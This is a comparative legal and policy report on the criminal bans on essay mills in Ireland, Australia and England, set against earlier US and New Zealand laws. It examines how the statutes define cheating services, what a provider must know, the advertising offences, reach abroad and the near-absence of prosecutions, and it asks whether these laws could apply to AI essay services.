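# Lessons from Essay Mill Bans for Regulating AI Cheating Services

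## Essay mills and the three national bans

Contract cheating happens when a student submits for credit work that a third party did for them without permission, usually for payment. The researchers Clarke and Lancaster coined the term in 2006. The third party can be a friend, a relative or a private tutor, but public debate has mostly been about essay mills, businesses that write assignments to order or sell ready-made ones. Ireland in 2019, Australia in 2020 and England in 2022 made it a crime to sell or advertise this service. The laws target suppliers, and universities can still fail or expel students who buy work.

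The three statutes use different names for what they prohibit, and all of them cover more than essays. In this report, "cheating service" covers all three and means any service, human or automated, that does assessed work the student must do personally.

### How an essay mill works

Essay mills are older than the internet. *Pens for Hire* (Buerger, 2022), a history of the North American business, reproduces a journalist's account of buying a paper in 1972 from Termpapers, Inc., in Washington. The man at the counter asked for the number of pages, the class, the instructor and the deadline, and whether the customer wanted footnotes. A paper already in the files cost $1.90 a page and a new one $3.85, cash in advance. The journalist paid $38.50 for ten pages of B-minus work that needed only a title page with a name on it.

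Freelancers wrote the papers. One New York firm used college graduates, who had to promise by contract that the work was original and that nobody else had prepared it. Many local shops were franchises. Bruce Inksetter, who ran one in Madison, Wisconsin, sold about 700 papers in about eight months and grossed about $10,000, most of which went to the franchisor in Boston.

Essay mills now sell through websites, where customers can often order a grade as well as a length. Assignment4U, a New Zealand site, passed orders to a network of tutors and offered a choice of an A or a B, according to New Zealand Police (2018). Draper and Reid-Hutchings examined 25 websites of UK-registered mills in *Are essay mills committing fraud* (2019). They found that 13 let the customer specify the quality of the work and 21 guaranteed that it would be free of plagiarism. This guarantee is valuable to buyers because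 universities' anti-plagiarism software looks for copied text, which a newly written essay doesn't contain.

Nearly every seller also attaches a disclaimer. The Washington order form of 1972 had the words "for research and reference purposes only" in capitals, and 24 of the 25 British sites in 2019 had a similar restriction. So the customer orders an essay to a deadline and a grade, but the product is described in the small print as a study aid. Much of the law on essay mills is meant to address that contradiction.

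### Why lawmakers targeted sellers

The Quality Assurance Agency for Higher Education (QAA), a charity concerned with standards in UK universities, made the fullest British case for a ban in *Essay Mills and the Case for Legislation*, published in June 2019. The agency saw no public interest in criminalising thousands of students whom universities could already punish. It also reported that some mills blackmailed their customers by threatening to expose them; a student union officer at Coventry University spoke of demands of up to £5,000. If buying an essay had also been a crime, customers would have had even more to hide.

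Acting against an essay mill can also take far less work than pursuing its customers, as it did in Wisconsin. The state obtained an order against Inksetter's business in October 1972, after a single hearing that June. From the papers the state had seized, the University of Wisconsin identified 582 viable cases against students and left individual instructors to judge them. Buerger records that by December, 162 cases had ended in a failed course, 193 in a lower grade and 124 in acquittal, with wide inconsistency between instructors.

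### Earlier laws in the United States and New Zealand

Several states passed laws against essay mills before California, where accounts of this legislation often begin. Four had laws before 1972: Virginia (1950), Maryland (1957), and Colorado and North Carolina (both 1963). The North Carolina General Assembly's *An Act to Prohibit the Procurement of Academic Credit Through Fraudulent Use* (1963) made it a misdemeanour to help a student obtain credit by fraud, named term papers and theses as examples, and exempted fellow students who were themselves under a college's discipline. More states, including New York, Illinois and Massachusetts, passed laws after the scandals of 1972. California's ban, which Justia's *2012 California Codes* (2012) traces to a statute of 1976, covers sellers who knew or should reasonably have known that a paper was for academic credit. In all, 17 states passed such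 laws. A court struck down Maryland's in 1975 on free-speech grounds, although the state has a ban again today.

Sellers usually responded by moving. Within two years of the Wisconsin case, out-of-state firms were advertising heavily on the Madison campus. In Massachusetts, where Boston University sued seven companies, one owner announced that he had taken his records to New Hampshire. The university then enlisted the US Postal Service, which could intercept the mills' incoming mail. A federal judge refused the injunction, but an appeals court reversed him in May 1973. The Postal Service was acting as what is now called an intermediary, a company or body that providers depend on to reach or charge their customers. Today's intermediaries include search engines, social networks, app stores, payment firms and internet providers.

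New Zealand followed in 2011. Its offence requires an intention to give a student an unfair advantage over others, and the maximum fine is NZ$10,000. *AI providers as criminal essay mills*, a comparative study of these laws, found only one application of the New Zealand law, which it dates to 2014. That case, Commissioner of Police v Li, concerned the site Assignment4U and began with a newspaper investigation. The broadcaster RNZ reported in *Couple made $4.6m selling assignments to students* (2018) that the New Zealand Qualifications Authority sought an injunction in 2013 against Ateama Limited, the company behind the site.

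The police never laid charges, according to Newstalk ZB, although QAA described the case as a prosecution. They asked the High Court to take more than NZ$4.6 million from Steven Li and Fan Yang under a civil procedure for recovering the proceeds of crime, which required proof only on the balance of probabilities. The couple replied that they had sold "model answers" as study aids, and that any student who handed one in had ignored the site's disclaimer. They settled without admitting liability during the first week of the trial in June 2018, for less than half that sum according to RNZ's *Alleged cheating services for students to pay $2m in settlement* (2018). No court therefore ruled on the disclaimer or on what counts as an unfair advantage.

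### Why British campaigners wanted a new offence

Britain already had the Fraud Act 2006, so campaigners had to explain why it was not enough. Section 2 of the Act makes it a crime to dishonestly make a false representation for gain. A guarantee of a plagiarism-free essay at a chosen grade might well qualify, since it implies that the buyer can safely submit the essay. But dishonesty was difficult to prove. Under R v Ghosh (1982), a jury had to decide whether ordinary honest people would call the conduct dishonest, and then whether the defendant had realised that they would. A mill could probably escape conviction on the second question by pointing to its disclaimer.

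In 2017 the Supreme Court removed that second question in Ivey v Genting Casinos, which weakened the campaigners' argument. Draper and Newton acknowledged this in *Using the law to tackle essay mills*, written at Swansea University around 2018, saying the change gave some hope of using existing law. Their remaining objections were mostly practical. A fraud case would probably start with a lecturer who suspected one essay and had to decide whether to call the police. It was unclear whether the university's online learning system would become a crime scene, or what would happen to the student while the case dragged on. The police and the Crown Prosecution Service, which prosecutes crimes in England and Wales, also had other priorities.

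Section 7 of the Act, on supplying articles for use in fraud, does not require dishonesty, but the prosecutor must prove that the seller knew of the fraud or intended it. Draper and Reid-Hutchings thought it unclear whether a mill "knows" what an essay is for if it carefully avoids asking. Prosecuting mills under section 7 also implies that the student who submits the essay is committing fraud, which QAA wanted to avoid.

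A court could always reject the disclaimers as a defence. In 1972 a New York judge, Abraham Gellinoff, dismissed the same excuse as unbelievable because the order form instructions made it clear that customers meant to pass the papers off as their own. But the state sought an injunction, not a conviction. After Ivey, the better arguments for a new British offence were cost and keeping students and staff out of court.

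The campaigners proposed strict liability, under which a provider could be convicted without proof that it knew or intended that the student would cheat. Draper and Newton compared this to the law on uninsured driving, where lack of intent is no defence. To protect honest businesses, their draft offence covered only work that nobody could reasonably consider the student's own. It also included a due diligence defence for providers who did not know, and could not with reasonable care have known, that a student might use the service to cheat. The prosecutor would only have to prove the sale, and the mill would have to prove this defence at its own expense.

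Ministers had worried about which services a ban should cover. In January 2017 Lord Storey, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed an offence on the New Zealand model. Baroness Goldie objected for the government that a student who can afford a tutor also has an unfair advantage, and she wanted to see what could be done without legislation first. By 2019 the agency had seen guidance issued to universities, three complaints made to the advertising regulator and a minister's appeal to PayPal, but no sign that use of the mills was falling. The leaders of 45 institutions and sector bodies had asked for action, including a law.

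### The three bans

Australia was responding to a scandal that emerged in 2014–15, when up to 1,000 students at 16 universities were found to have hired a Sydney essay mill called MyMaster. In Ireland, Quality and Qualifications Ireland (QQI), the state agency for standards in education and training, asked for the ban, according to eolas Magazine's *Clamping down on academic cheating in Ireland*. England's offences were added late to a bill on skills, a concession that peers won in the House of Lords.

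| | Ireland | Australia | England |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Passed** | Signed 23 July 2019 | Parliament 26 August 2020; Royal Assent 3 September 2020 | Royal Assent 28 April 2022 |
| **In force** | 8 November 2019 | 4 September 2020 | 28 June 2022 |
| **Enforcing body** | QQI, which can bring summary (lower-court) prosecutions | Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency (TEQSA) | Police and Crown Prosecution Service |
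| **Maximum penalty** | €100,000 fine, five years in prison, or both | Two years in prison, 500 penalty units, or both; fines up to five times higher for companies | A fine; the Act gives no figure |
| **Students covered** | Further and higher education; not school courses for the Junior or Leaving Certificate | Higher education: Australian courses, and foreign courses taught at Australian premises | Universities, colleges and sixth forms in England; also anyone over compulsory school age entered for a regulated qualification there |

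The Irish ban amended an older statute, and the exclusion for schools appears in the consolidated text, Revised Acts' *Qualifications and Quality Assurance (Education and Training) Act 2012* (2012). The five-year maximum applies only after a trial on indictment, the procedure for serious crimes. In the summary cases that QQI can bring itself, the maximum is 12 months in prison (Revised Acts, 2012). The Irish signature date comes from the Oireachtas (2021), the national parliament, and the commencement date comes from the Irish Statute Book (2025).

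Australia is the only one of the three to add a civil penalty, which a court can order a wrongdoer to pay the state without a criminal conviction. The Parliament of Australia's *Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency Amendment (Prohibiting Academic Cheating Services) Act* (2020) sets it at the same 500 units, again with a fivefold maximum for companies. According to TEQSA's *Legislation*, someone who does a student's work for free faces only this civil penalty, while a commercial provider also risks prosecution. The government raises the value of a penalty unit from time to time. At the 2020 rate of A$222, given in AFSA's *Penalty units*, 500 units came to A$111,000. At the rate of A$364 that has applied since July 2026, given in the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Penalty provisions* (2026), they come to A$182,000, or A$910,000 for a company.

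The English offences came into force on 28 June 2022, two months after Royal Assent, according to the official text of the *Skills and Post-16 Education Act* (2022). The Department for Education gave the same date to The PIE News (2023), a trade publication on international education. On 26 May, a month before the offences took effect, the skills minister told universities in *Criminalisation of Essay Mills* (Burghart, 2022) that providing contract cheating services was "now a criminal offence".

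Five months later, in November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which could write a passable essay on request within minutes. The two events were unrelated, but legislators had drafted broadly to catch sellers who never admit what they are selling. *AI providers as criminal essay mills* argues that several of the resulting laws may apply even to general-purpose chatbots. This raises the questions of whether bans written for businesses with human writers also cover software that does the same work, and whether anyone could enforce them against it.

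## What the laws prohibit and what a provider must know

Tutors, proofreaders and publishers of study guides also sell help with assignments, so each of the three statutes has to distinguish doing a student's work from helping with it. The English and Australian definitions require a judgement about whether the work still counts as the student's own, or how much of it someone else did. The Irish offences depend more on what the provider did and intended. These choices affect how easily a seller can use a disclaimer to avoid liability and how much legal risk honest tutors face.

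### England: work that is no longer the student's own

The *Skills and Post-16 Education Act 2022* bans providing a "relevant service", which means completing all or part of an assignment on a student's behalf so that the result "could not reasonably be considered" the student's personal work. The word "part" is broad by itself, since a proofreader who rewrites a sentence has arguably completed part of an essay. The reasonableness test narrows it, because most people would still call that essay the student's own.

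Section 26 treats supplying material as completing an assignment if the student could use the material in the assignment and it meets one of two further conditions. Either the provider prepared the material in connection with the assignment, which covers custom essays, or the material has not been "published generally", which covers ready-made essays even if they were written years before the customer enrolled. This addresses the defence that an essay mill completed nothing and only sold the student something to read.

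Free material open to everyone counts as generally published, and so does anything in a widely available publication that also contains other educational content. The official explanatory notes on Part 4 of the Act give the BBC's free revision site, Bitesize, and printed revision guides as examples. According to the notes, a menu of essays for sale does not qualify because it contains no other educational material. A website that sold subscriptions to essays bundled with study guides might try to claim the exemption.

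The provider must also act "in commercial circumstances", meaning in the course of business or on a commission from someone else's business. The second alternative covers freelance writers. The assignment must be one that the student is required to do personally for a course or qualification. This includes homework but not an essay written unprompted. "Personally" allows any help the institution permits, such as a supervisor's comments on the first draft of a dissertation or a scribe for an injured student.

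When the government proposed these clauses in October 2021, the Labour peer Baroness Sherlock asked whether the writer, the promoter, the staff or the owners would commit the offence (Hansard's *Skills and Post-16 Education Bill [HL] Debate* (2021)). Under the Act, anyone who provides or arranges the service can commit it. If a company commits the offence, its directors and managers are also guilty if they consented to it, connived at it or allowed it through neglect. Sherlock also asked whether a mill that resold one essay to 15 more students would commit one offence or many. The Act does not address this directly, but the offence concerns a service for "a student", which suggests that each sale is a separate offence. A student who only uses the service is not an accomplice.

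### Australia: a substantial part of the task

Section 5 of Australia's *Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency Act 2011* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2011) defines an academic cheating service as one that provides work to students, or undertakes work for them, where the work is, or could reasonably be regarded as, the whole or a "substantial part" of an assessment task they must do personally. Assessment tasks include essays, exams, presentations, practical placements and any other assessable part of a course, even if optional. In March 2026, Federal Court judge Lenehan (2026) read "work" in *Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency v Chegg, Inc* as the intellectual labour itself and not merely its product.

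Australia added the word "substantial" in response to complaints about an earlier draft, which had covered "any part" of a piece of work. According to a digest written for the Parliament of Australia, Universities Australia, which represents the country's universities, objected that the draft might catch relatives who proofread an essay and suggested a few extra lines. The draft might also have caught a student whose old essay someone else had submitted without permission, or a group member who did most of a shared project. England instead kept the word "part" and relied on the reasonableness test to exclude such cases.

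Section 114A uses this definition for both a crime and a civil penalty. It is a crime to provide the service, offer it or arrange for someone else to provide it, for a commercial purpose. Any purpose relating to financial gain or reward is commercial, so the provider need not be running a business. The civil penalty covers the same conduct without the commercial purpose.

Lawmakers disagreed about whether to penalise unpaid help. In the Parliament of Australia, the Greens moved an amendment to limit the civil penalty to commercial services. Tracey Bretag, a researcher on academic integrity at the University of South Australia, had argued that the law should cover unpaid help too. Her research found that Australian students who outsourced their work mostly turned to people they knew, while international students were much more likely to use a professional service. She feared that banning only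 commercial services would in effect target international students and leave help from friends and family alone. The Act's civil penalty still covers unpaid help.

In both criminal and civil cases, the regulator does not have to prove that the provider served any particular student. The English supply offence has no equivalent rule. It also does not cover merely offering a service, which a prosecutor in England would have to pursue as advertising.

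### Ireland: acting in the learner's stead

Section 43A of the Irish Act, in the consolidated text from Revised Acts, makes it an offence to undertake a learner's assignment "in the enrolled learner's stead", in whole or in part, without authorisation from the person who set it. The same rule covers anyone who sits an exam for a learner, sends a substitute or passes on answers during the exam. The section does not mention intent for any of these acts.

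It does require intent for a separate offence of providing an assignment or arranging for someone to provide it. The person must intend to give the learner an unfair advantage over others in a similar position. This offence also covers supplying exam answers before the exam starts.

A custom essay seems to fit both descriptions, and a mill that hires freelancers has a reason to prefer the second. The freelancer clearly undertakes the assignment in the learner's stead. The company only arranges this, and for assignments the section mentions arranging only where it also requires intent. A prosecutor could reasonably answer that a company acts through the people it pays, but the company could contest this.

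The Irish wording also has no "substantial part" threshold and no test of whether the finished work is still the student's, so the distinction between help and substitution depends almost entirely on the phrase "in the enrolled learner's stead". The offences have no commercial requirement, so they apply to friends and relatives as well as businesses.

### Proving what the provider knew

The Irish intent requirement is the easiest for mills to contest. A prosecutor who relies on it must show that the seller meant to give the customer an unfair advantage. The seller can cite its disclaimer as evidence of an innocent purpose, which the prosecutor must then disprove. New Zealand's offence has the same weakness.

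Prosecutors may not have to prove intent if they can show that someone acted in the learner's place, because that offence has no stated intent requirement. But this does not guarantee strict liability, because courts in common-law countries usually presume that a serious crime requires some guilty knowledge, and this one carries up to five years in prison.

The Australian Act applies strict liability to the facts that mills would otherwise dispute. The prosecutor need not prove that the provider knew the customer was on a covered course, or knew the work was a substantial part of a task the student had to do personally. According to the digest for the Parliament of Australia, the prosecutor must still prove that the provider intended to provide, offer or arrange the service, and was at least reckless about whether it was for a commercial purpose. A business with a price list will struggle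 to deny either, because the list shows that it offers the service for money.

According to the digest, strict liability is meant to stop sellers from escaping liability by labelling essays "for example only". The Australian offence doesn't depend on what the customer does with the essay, so the seller's expectations about its use are largely irrelevant. The general criminal law still allows a defence of reasonable mistake of fact. A provider might use it if a student had misled them about the nature of the task, but a mill that takes orders by deadline and grade would struggle to.

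In a civil case the regulator doesn't have to prove fault, and it need only prove its case on the balance of probabilities. Chegg, an American homework-help company, forbade students in its terms of use to submit its answers as their own, and it reminded them of an honour code whenever they posted a question. It still admitted three contraventions. These policies did not prevent liability, but Lenehan took them into account in setting the penalty.

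England combined strict liability with a defence, as Draper and Newton had proposed. In late 2021, Gareth Crossman and Michael Draper called this "limited strict liability". Lord Storey, who had introduced three private member's bills on the subject, told the Lords that Parliament very rarely accepts strict liability offences but that strict liability was needed for this offence.

Once the prosecutor has proved the supply, the defendant can escape conviction by proving ignorance of any one of the following:

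- that the student would or might use the material in the assignment;
- that the student had to complete the assignment personally;
- that the service was not among the kinds of help the institution permitted.

The defendant must also show that reasonable diligence would not have revealed the fact. The word "might" makes the defence difficult for a mill, which would have to show that it could not have discovered even a possibility that a customer who ordered an essay on a set question, at a chosen grade, would use it.

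The prosecutor must prove the offence beyond reasonable doubt, while the defendant need only prove the defence on the balance of probabilities. Making defendants prove anything still puts some pressure on the presumption of innocence. The Department for Education's October 2021 *Skills and Post-16 Education Bill European Convention on Human Rights Supplementary Memorandum* defends this by arguing that a provider knows what precautions it took and what it learned from them, whereas a prosecutor would have to work this out from the outside. It also cites the need to protect academic standards and shield students from the services.

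Under section 27(5), a standard written term stating any of the three facts in the provider's favour, for example that the student will not use the essay in an assignment, is not sufficient evidence of the defence by itself. A provider can still put its terms before the court together with evidence that it checked what customers were doing, such as records of orders it refused. The rule covers only standard terms, so a student's individual assurance that a lecturer had approved the help might carry more weight, although the provider would have to explain why it was reasonable to believe the student.

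Requiring intent is the simplest way for a law to protect honest tutors. A tutor who writes a sample paragraph to demonstrate a technique, and later learns that the student copied it into an essay, did not intend to give an unfair advantage. But an essay mill can also claim that it only provides samples, and cite its terms of use as evidence. If the law does not require intent, neither the mill nor the tutor can use this defense, so the law has to protect the tutor in another way.

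In Australia, protection for tutors and editors comes mainly from the word "substantial". The government thought this word made specific exemptions for them unnecessary, according to passages from its explanatory memorandum in IPEd's *Deterring academic cheating services*, an article for professional editors. England has the reasonableness test, the allowance for permitted assistance and the diligence defence. English law is safer for tutors, but a tutor who has to rely on the diligence defence is already in court and must produce the evidence. That still seems better than Irish law, where mills can contest intent under one offence and tutors have little protection beyond the word "stead" under the other.

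### Advertising a cheating service

All three countries made advertising a separate offence, so authorities can prove it without finding an essay that a student has bought. A website offering to write assignments can be enough evidence by itself.

The English advertising offence, in section 28, applies to a person who arranges an advertisement that offers their own service or presents them as able to provide or arrange one. It applies even if people other than students also see the advertisement. The section has no diligence defence and leaves out the requirement of commercial circumstances, so on its wording a person who advertised a free essay-writing service would commit a crime even though providing the service would be legal.

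The English offence doesn't cover a newspaper, search engine or social network that merely carries a mill's advertisement, because the advertised service is not its own. Crossman and Draper considered a student whom a mill pays to hand out flyers. They thought the mill would commit the offence by producing the flyers and arranging their distribution, and that the student could at most be guilty of aiding the mill. They doubted that prosecutors would charge the student.

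Australia and Ireland both extended their offences to publishers. Section 114B of the Australian Act covers anyone who advertises a cheating service or publishes or broadcasts an advertisement for one. The criminal offence applies only if the person or the service has a commercial purpose. It has no strict liability clause, so a prosecutor would have to prove more about a publisher's state of mind than about an essay mill's. The civil version requires no proof of fault, so a website could in principle face a penalty for an advertisement it had never examined.

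The Irish rules for advertisers and publishers make the same distinction as the supply offences. A person who advertises that they will do an assignment in a learner's stead commits an offence, and the section mentions no knowledge or intent. If the advertisement is for providing assignments, the advertiser or publisher must know that the service gives, or would give, learners an unfair advantage. A mill that calls its product a study aid will therefore prefer to say that it provides assignments. Its advertisement may still reveal that the work is meant to be submitted if it promises a grade or a text that will pass a plagiarism check, since someone who only wants to read an example has little use for either.

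### Providers in other countries

A mill can write for students in Manchester or Melbourne from almost anywhere, so territorial reach may matter as much as the definition. The Australian Act expressly extends to conduct outside Australia, and its offences use the widest category of jurisdiction in the federal Criminal Code. The national regulator, TEQSA, says the ban covers any person "in Australia or elsewhere". The student's course provides the connection with Australia. Chegg is an American company whose answers were written by people working for an Indian subsidiary.

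The Australian Act does not cover every case within Australia, because the federal parliament has no express power over education. Section 114C therefore ties the ban to powers the parliament does have, such as those over interstate trade, communications, corporations and foreign nationals. The government accepted that some cases would fall outside these powers, and gave the example of help provided to a domestic student within a single state without any use of the post or electronic communications. A housemate's help might fit that description, but few commercial mills work that way.

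England's Act has no similar clause on conduct abroad. The cheating offences extend to England and Wales but protect only courses and qualifications in England. A mill in London that sold essays only to university students in Scotland would therefore not commit the supply offence. Baroness Sherlock asked in the Lords whether committing the offence in England and Wales meant that the website had to be hosted there, the company registered there, or the owners and writers living there. The cheating provisions do not specify which of these connections is enough.

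Crossman and Draper believed that most mills were based outside the United Kingdom and that the law would not apply to them. They expected the law to do more through its effect on the companies that carry mills' advertising and websites. The question may be less settled when a foreign mill sends a finished essay to a student in England, since some of the conduct arguably happens where the student receives the work. But a prosecutor would have to establish that point before proving anything about the essay itself.

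Section 43A of the Irish Act also does not mention conduct abroad. Courts normally presume that a criminal offence applies only to conduct within the country unless the legislature has provided otherwise, so an Irish prosecutor would probably have to show that a foreign mill did part of the prohibited act in Ireland.

### How the definitions apply to human services

The table shows only how these laws treat six kinds of help with an assignment that the student must complete personally. A university may punish the student in all six cases.

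| Service | England | Australia | Ireland |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Custom essay for payment** | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited, though a firm that only arranges the writing may dispute intent |
| **Essay from a paid essay bank** | Prohibited | Depends on how closely it fits the set task | Prohibited if the seller intends an unfair advantage |
| **"Model answer" to the set question** | Prohibited if written for the assignment and sold | Prohibited if it is a substantial part of the task | Seller may dispute intent |
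| **Proofreading** | Normally lawful | Normally lawful | Probably lawful |
| **Tutor's outline of the argument** | Probably lawful | Probably lawful | Unclear |
| **Essay by a friend, free of charge** | Lawful | Civil penalty | Prohibited |

England's detailed drafting is useful for dealing with essay banks. The Department for Education explained that it had included a presumption to cover customers who choose from a catalogue. If a student seeks a cheating service for an assignment, the law treats whatever the student receives as provided in connection with that assignment, even if the seller never learned the question. Australia has no such presumption. According to IPEd's summary, the Australian government's supplementary explanations gave students who sell study notes or pass on old assignments as examples of people who are not providing cheating services. A business that sold old essays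 could cite these examples, but its position would be weaker if it matched essays to current courses and questions, because a reasonable person might then regard the essay as a substantial part of a student's task.

The label "model answer" makes no difference under the English definition, which depends on whether the student could use the material. A complete answer written for the student's own question meets the definition whatever the seller calls it, whereas a model answer in a revision guide is normally exempt. Under the Australian memorandum, "incidental or inconsequential" example answers are acceptable, but a full solution to a live assignment does not fit that description. In Ireland the label could matter because it supports the seller's account of its intentions.

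Proofreaders have the clearest guidance. The notes on *Part 4* exclude proofreading and tutoring from the ban in England because the work generally remains the student's. In an example from the Australian memorandum, a doctoral student pays Claire to correct the grammar, typing errors and formatting of a thesis. Claire has not broken the law because she has not provided a substantial part of the thesis. The memorandum allows assistance that doesn't change the intent or meaning of the student's work, but an editor who reorganised the chapters and supplied missing arguments may well have changed both.

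The tutor's outline is harder to classify. The tutor prepared it in connection with the assignment and the student could use it, so under the English Act the tutor may have completed "part" of the assignment. But the student still has to find the evidence and write the essay, and a court could reasonably consider that personal work, which would protect the tutor. In Australia an outline is probably not a substantial part of an essay. The English and Australian answers could both change if the assignment was to write an outline, as it sometimes is early in a dissertation course, because the tutor would then have done the whole task. The Irish section covers even part of an assignment if the tutor did it in the learner's stead, so a court would have to decide when suggesting an argument becomes making it for the student.

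A friend who writes the whole essay does more than the tutor but commits no supply offence in England, because the friend is not acting in the course of business. Crossman and Draper thought this would hold even if the student occasionally paid. In Australia, payment could turn the friend's civil contravention into a crime, because any financial reward can satisfy the commercial purpose requirement. The Irish offence doesn't depend on payment, so a sister who writes her brother's college essay as a favour could face the same charge as a professional essay mill.

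## Who enforces the criminal offences in England and Ireland

England left enforcement of its ban to the police and the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which deal with most other crimes. Ireland gave its education agency, QQI, the power to prosecute. There is no public record of a conviction under either ban.

### England's prosecution record

In December 2025 the BBC reported that neither the CPS nor the Department for Education had a record of any offence under the Act reaching a first hearing in a magistrates' court. Nearly all criminal cases in England begin in these courts, so the lack of records suggests that prosecutors brought no cases in the ban's first three and a half years. There are no known reports of a charge since then.

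Court records would not include an investigation the police dropped, a seller who closed after a warning, or a case against a mill under another law, such as the Fraud Act. The department doesn't prosecute anyone, so its answer mainly shows that it had not heard of a case.

The government had reason to expect few prosecutions. In May 2019 a member of the Lords asked how many essay mills the authorities had prosecuted or closed. Viscount Younger of Leckie replied for the government that countries with laws against essay mills appeared to have had limited success in prosecuting (Parallel Parliament, *Students*, 2019). Shortly before the English ban became law, Tom Yates of QAA, which had campaigned for the ban, told a conference that "we don't anticipate many prosecutions in practice". Times Higher Education, a trade magazine, reported that nobody had yet decided how the CPS would handle these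 cases.

### Why cases do not reach an English court

A prosecution normally starts with a complaint, and the people who know most about an essay mill are its customers. Satisfied customers have no reason to complain, and those who received a bad essay or a blackmail demand would have to admit to misconduct and risk expulsion to report the seller.

Universities are the next most likely to complain. In a letter of May 2022, the skills minister, Burghart, encouraged them to report illegal essay mills to the police, but he named no unit or contact. A university also has little need to know who wrote an essay, because it can penalise the student once it is satisfied that the student did not write it. Tracing the seller would take more work without changing the result.

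Lecturers at Cardiff University doubted that a student had written an assignment because the style did not fit, according to *Essay mills preying on vulnerable students three years after ban*, an article by student journalists at InterCardiff. While the lecturers were deliberating, the actual writer complained to the module leader that the student had not paid him. The university investigated, believed him and made the student resit the assignment for a capped mark. Cardiff is in Wales, so the English ban did not cover the course. But an English university in the same position could also have closed the matter by penalising the student, even though the seller had identified himself and admitted the sale.

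If a university reports an essay mill to the police, the police have to identify the people behind the website, connect them to an assignment or an advertisement, and preserve evidence that a court will accept. The police have the powers to do this, but they have no specialist unit for essay mills, and the maximum penalty is a fine. New Zealand's Qualifications Authority can enter premises and issue compliance notices, although it cannot prosecute. *AI providers as criminal essay mills* points out that England has no clear equivalent.

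The Office for Students (OfS), which regulates universities in England, has no duty to investigate essay mills. It signed an agreement with National Trading Standards, a consumer protection body, which promised to examine every case the OfS referred. According to The PIE News' *Essay mills targeting international students in the UK* (2023), the agreement concerns breaches of consumer protection law, and each body decides case by case whether to act. The agreement could help against a mill that lies to its customers about its writers or refunds. But it relies on the OfS to find the mills, and it does not make anyone responsible for enforcing the new offences.

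QAA knew the market better than any other English body and might have become an informal place to send complaints, but it gave up its statutory role in England soon after the ban. As the designated quality body, it had assessed the quality and standards of universities for the OfS. The English system required less transparent assessments than QAA's international accreditation allowed, so QAA could not keep both, and the role passed to the OfS by default. *AI providers as criminal essay mills* predicts that informal referrals will stay low as a result. QAA's withdrawal probably had a modest effect, since its statutory job was to assess universities and it never had the power to prosecute a mill. It still advises universities on cheating.

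When the police send a case to the CPS, it considers whether there is a realistic prospect of conviction and whether a prosecution is in the public interest. The first essay mill case would be expensive relative to the likely fine, because the court would have to interpret the reasonableness test, the diligence defence and possibly the Act's reach abroad for the first time. Yates thought the CPS had a less obvious incentive to bring such a case than an education regulator would. A university could in principle bring a private prosecution, which English law generally allows, but it would bear the whole cost of a case that benefited every other university too.

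Many suppliers are also abroad. Times Higher Education reported that price comparison websites listed up to 1,000 companies, most of them overseas. A seller in the BBC's report was based in Dubai. The owner of a Mumbai firm with about 50 writers told InterCardiff that it produced nearly 60 essays a week, mostly for UK universities. He acknowledged that the business was not strictly legal but had little fear of trouble. Extradition is usually available only for offences that carry a prison sentence, so prosecutors would have difficulty bringing him to court even if they could establish that the English ban applied to him.

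But some sellers are connected to Britain, including the UK-registered mills that Draper and Reid-Hutchings examined. In 2023 *AI providers as criminal essay mills* found an English company behind the domain name of EssayAid, an AI essay service that advertised on TikTok, and judged that it was probably committing both the supply and the advertising offences. A British registration may be little more than a postal address, but it gives investigators somewhere to start, and an advertising charge needs no evidence from customers. Foreign sellers and silent customers could explain why prosecutions are rare, but they are a less convincing explanation for a complete absence of cases. That probably has more to do with nobody having the specific job of finding and building them.

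Nick Hillman, director of the Higher Education Policy Institute, a think tank, made a similar complaint early in 2023. The PIE News had found mills openly advertising on Twitter, and Hillman said that journalists having to discover this suggested official bodies were not monitoring the new law as they might in other areas. The Department for Education replied that students and universities were the front line of defence and that the law was meant to strengthen their work.

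### Ireland's regulator and its power to prosecute

Ireland assigned enforcement to QQI, whose *Prosecution of contract cheating* gives an email address for reporting suspected offences. Any case too serious for the lower courts would have to go to the Director of Public Prosecutions.

There is no known record of a prosecution by QQI, which has had the power to prosecute since November 2019. Its page on prosecution lists the offences and penalties but no cases. This is weaker evidence than the BBC's finding for England, which came from official records.

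QQI emphasised cooperation from the beginning. When the law came into force, its chief executive, Padraig Walsh, promised an "extensive programme of collaboration" with students, institutions, publishers and advertisers, as eolas Magazine reported. The programme was to help publishers and advertisers understand their new legal duties. QQI also signed an agreement with TEQSA, its Australian counterpart, to share information and advice about contract cheating.

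Within ten days of the law taking effect, QQI (2019) announced the National Academic Integrity Network, which brings together public and private colleges and student representatives. The network was set up to identify good practice and develop ways for colleges to report and penalise cheating. In 2021 the network and QQI published national principles with a glossary, so that colleges would use the same terms for the same misconduct. The update described in QQI's *National principles and lexicon will strengthen academic integrity* (2026) adds terms such as "prompt engineering" and extends the definition of plagiarism to cover AI. These measures help colleges decide students' cases, but they put little direct pressure on sellers.

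QQI's regular alerts are closer to enforcement. Every six weeks since March 2021, it has sent colleges an updated list of websites that offer to write assignments, and colleges have reported similar sites to QQI. No English body is known to keep such a list of suspected sites. QQI also arranged ways to report offending posts and search results to TikTok, Google, Facebook and Instagram, according to The Journal's *Essay mills suspected of hiring 'promoters' within colleges to gather information*.

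The same article describes a QQI memo about students who had received messages offering help with specific essays they had to write. QQI suspected that mills were getting the details from other students, who received discounts in return or were hired as "promoters" on campus. A promoter in Dublin is much easier to prosecute than a website owner in Mumbai, and one who circulated a mill's advertisements might be guilty of publishing them. But QQI would then be taking students to court under a law meant for suppliers, and the mill could probably hire another promoter.

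More than four years after receiving its powers, QQI held a public consultation from February to 30 April 2024 on a white paper about how it intended to implement section 43A (QQI, 2024). It had already circulated the paper to colleges. *Students may be punished if caught using artificial intelligence under new measures* (The Irish Times, 2023) suggests that the white paper covered much more than essay mills. Under the white paper, colleges could withdraw awards obtained by cheating. They should also have a process for notifying the professional body if someone who helped a student cheat belonged to a regulated profession. An accountant who wrote essays on the side could therefore face professional discipline without a criminal trial, though this would not affect an anonymous freelancer abroad.

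The Irish record makes it harder to blame England's lack of prosecutions entirely on leaving enforcement to the police and the CPS. QQI understands education, has the power to prosecute and receives regular reports about suspicious websites, yet no prosecution is on record. It shares some of England's difficulties, since many of the sellers are abroad, and it may also be short of money for this work. *AI providers as criminal essay mills* found no country except Australia that had set aside a budget for acting against cheating services. Australia's was A$660,000 a year on top of an initial grant.

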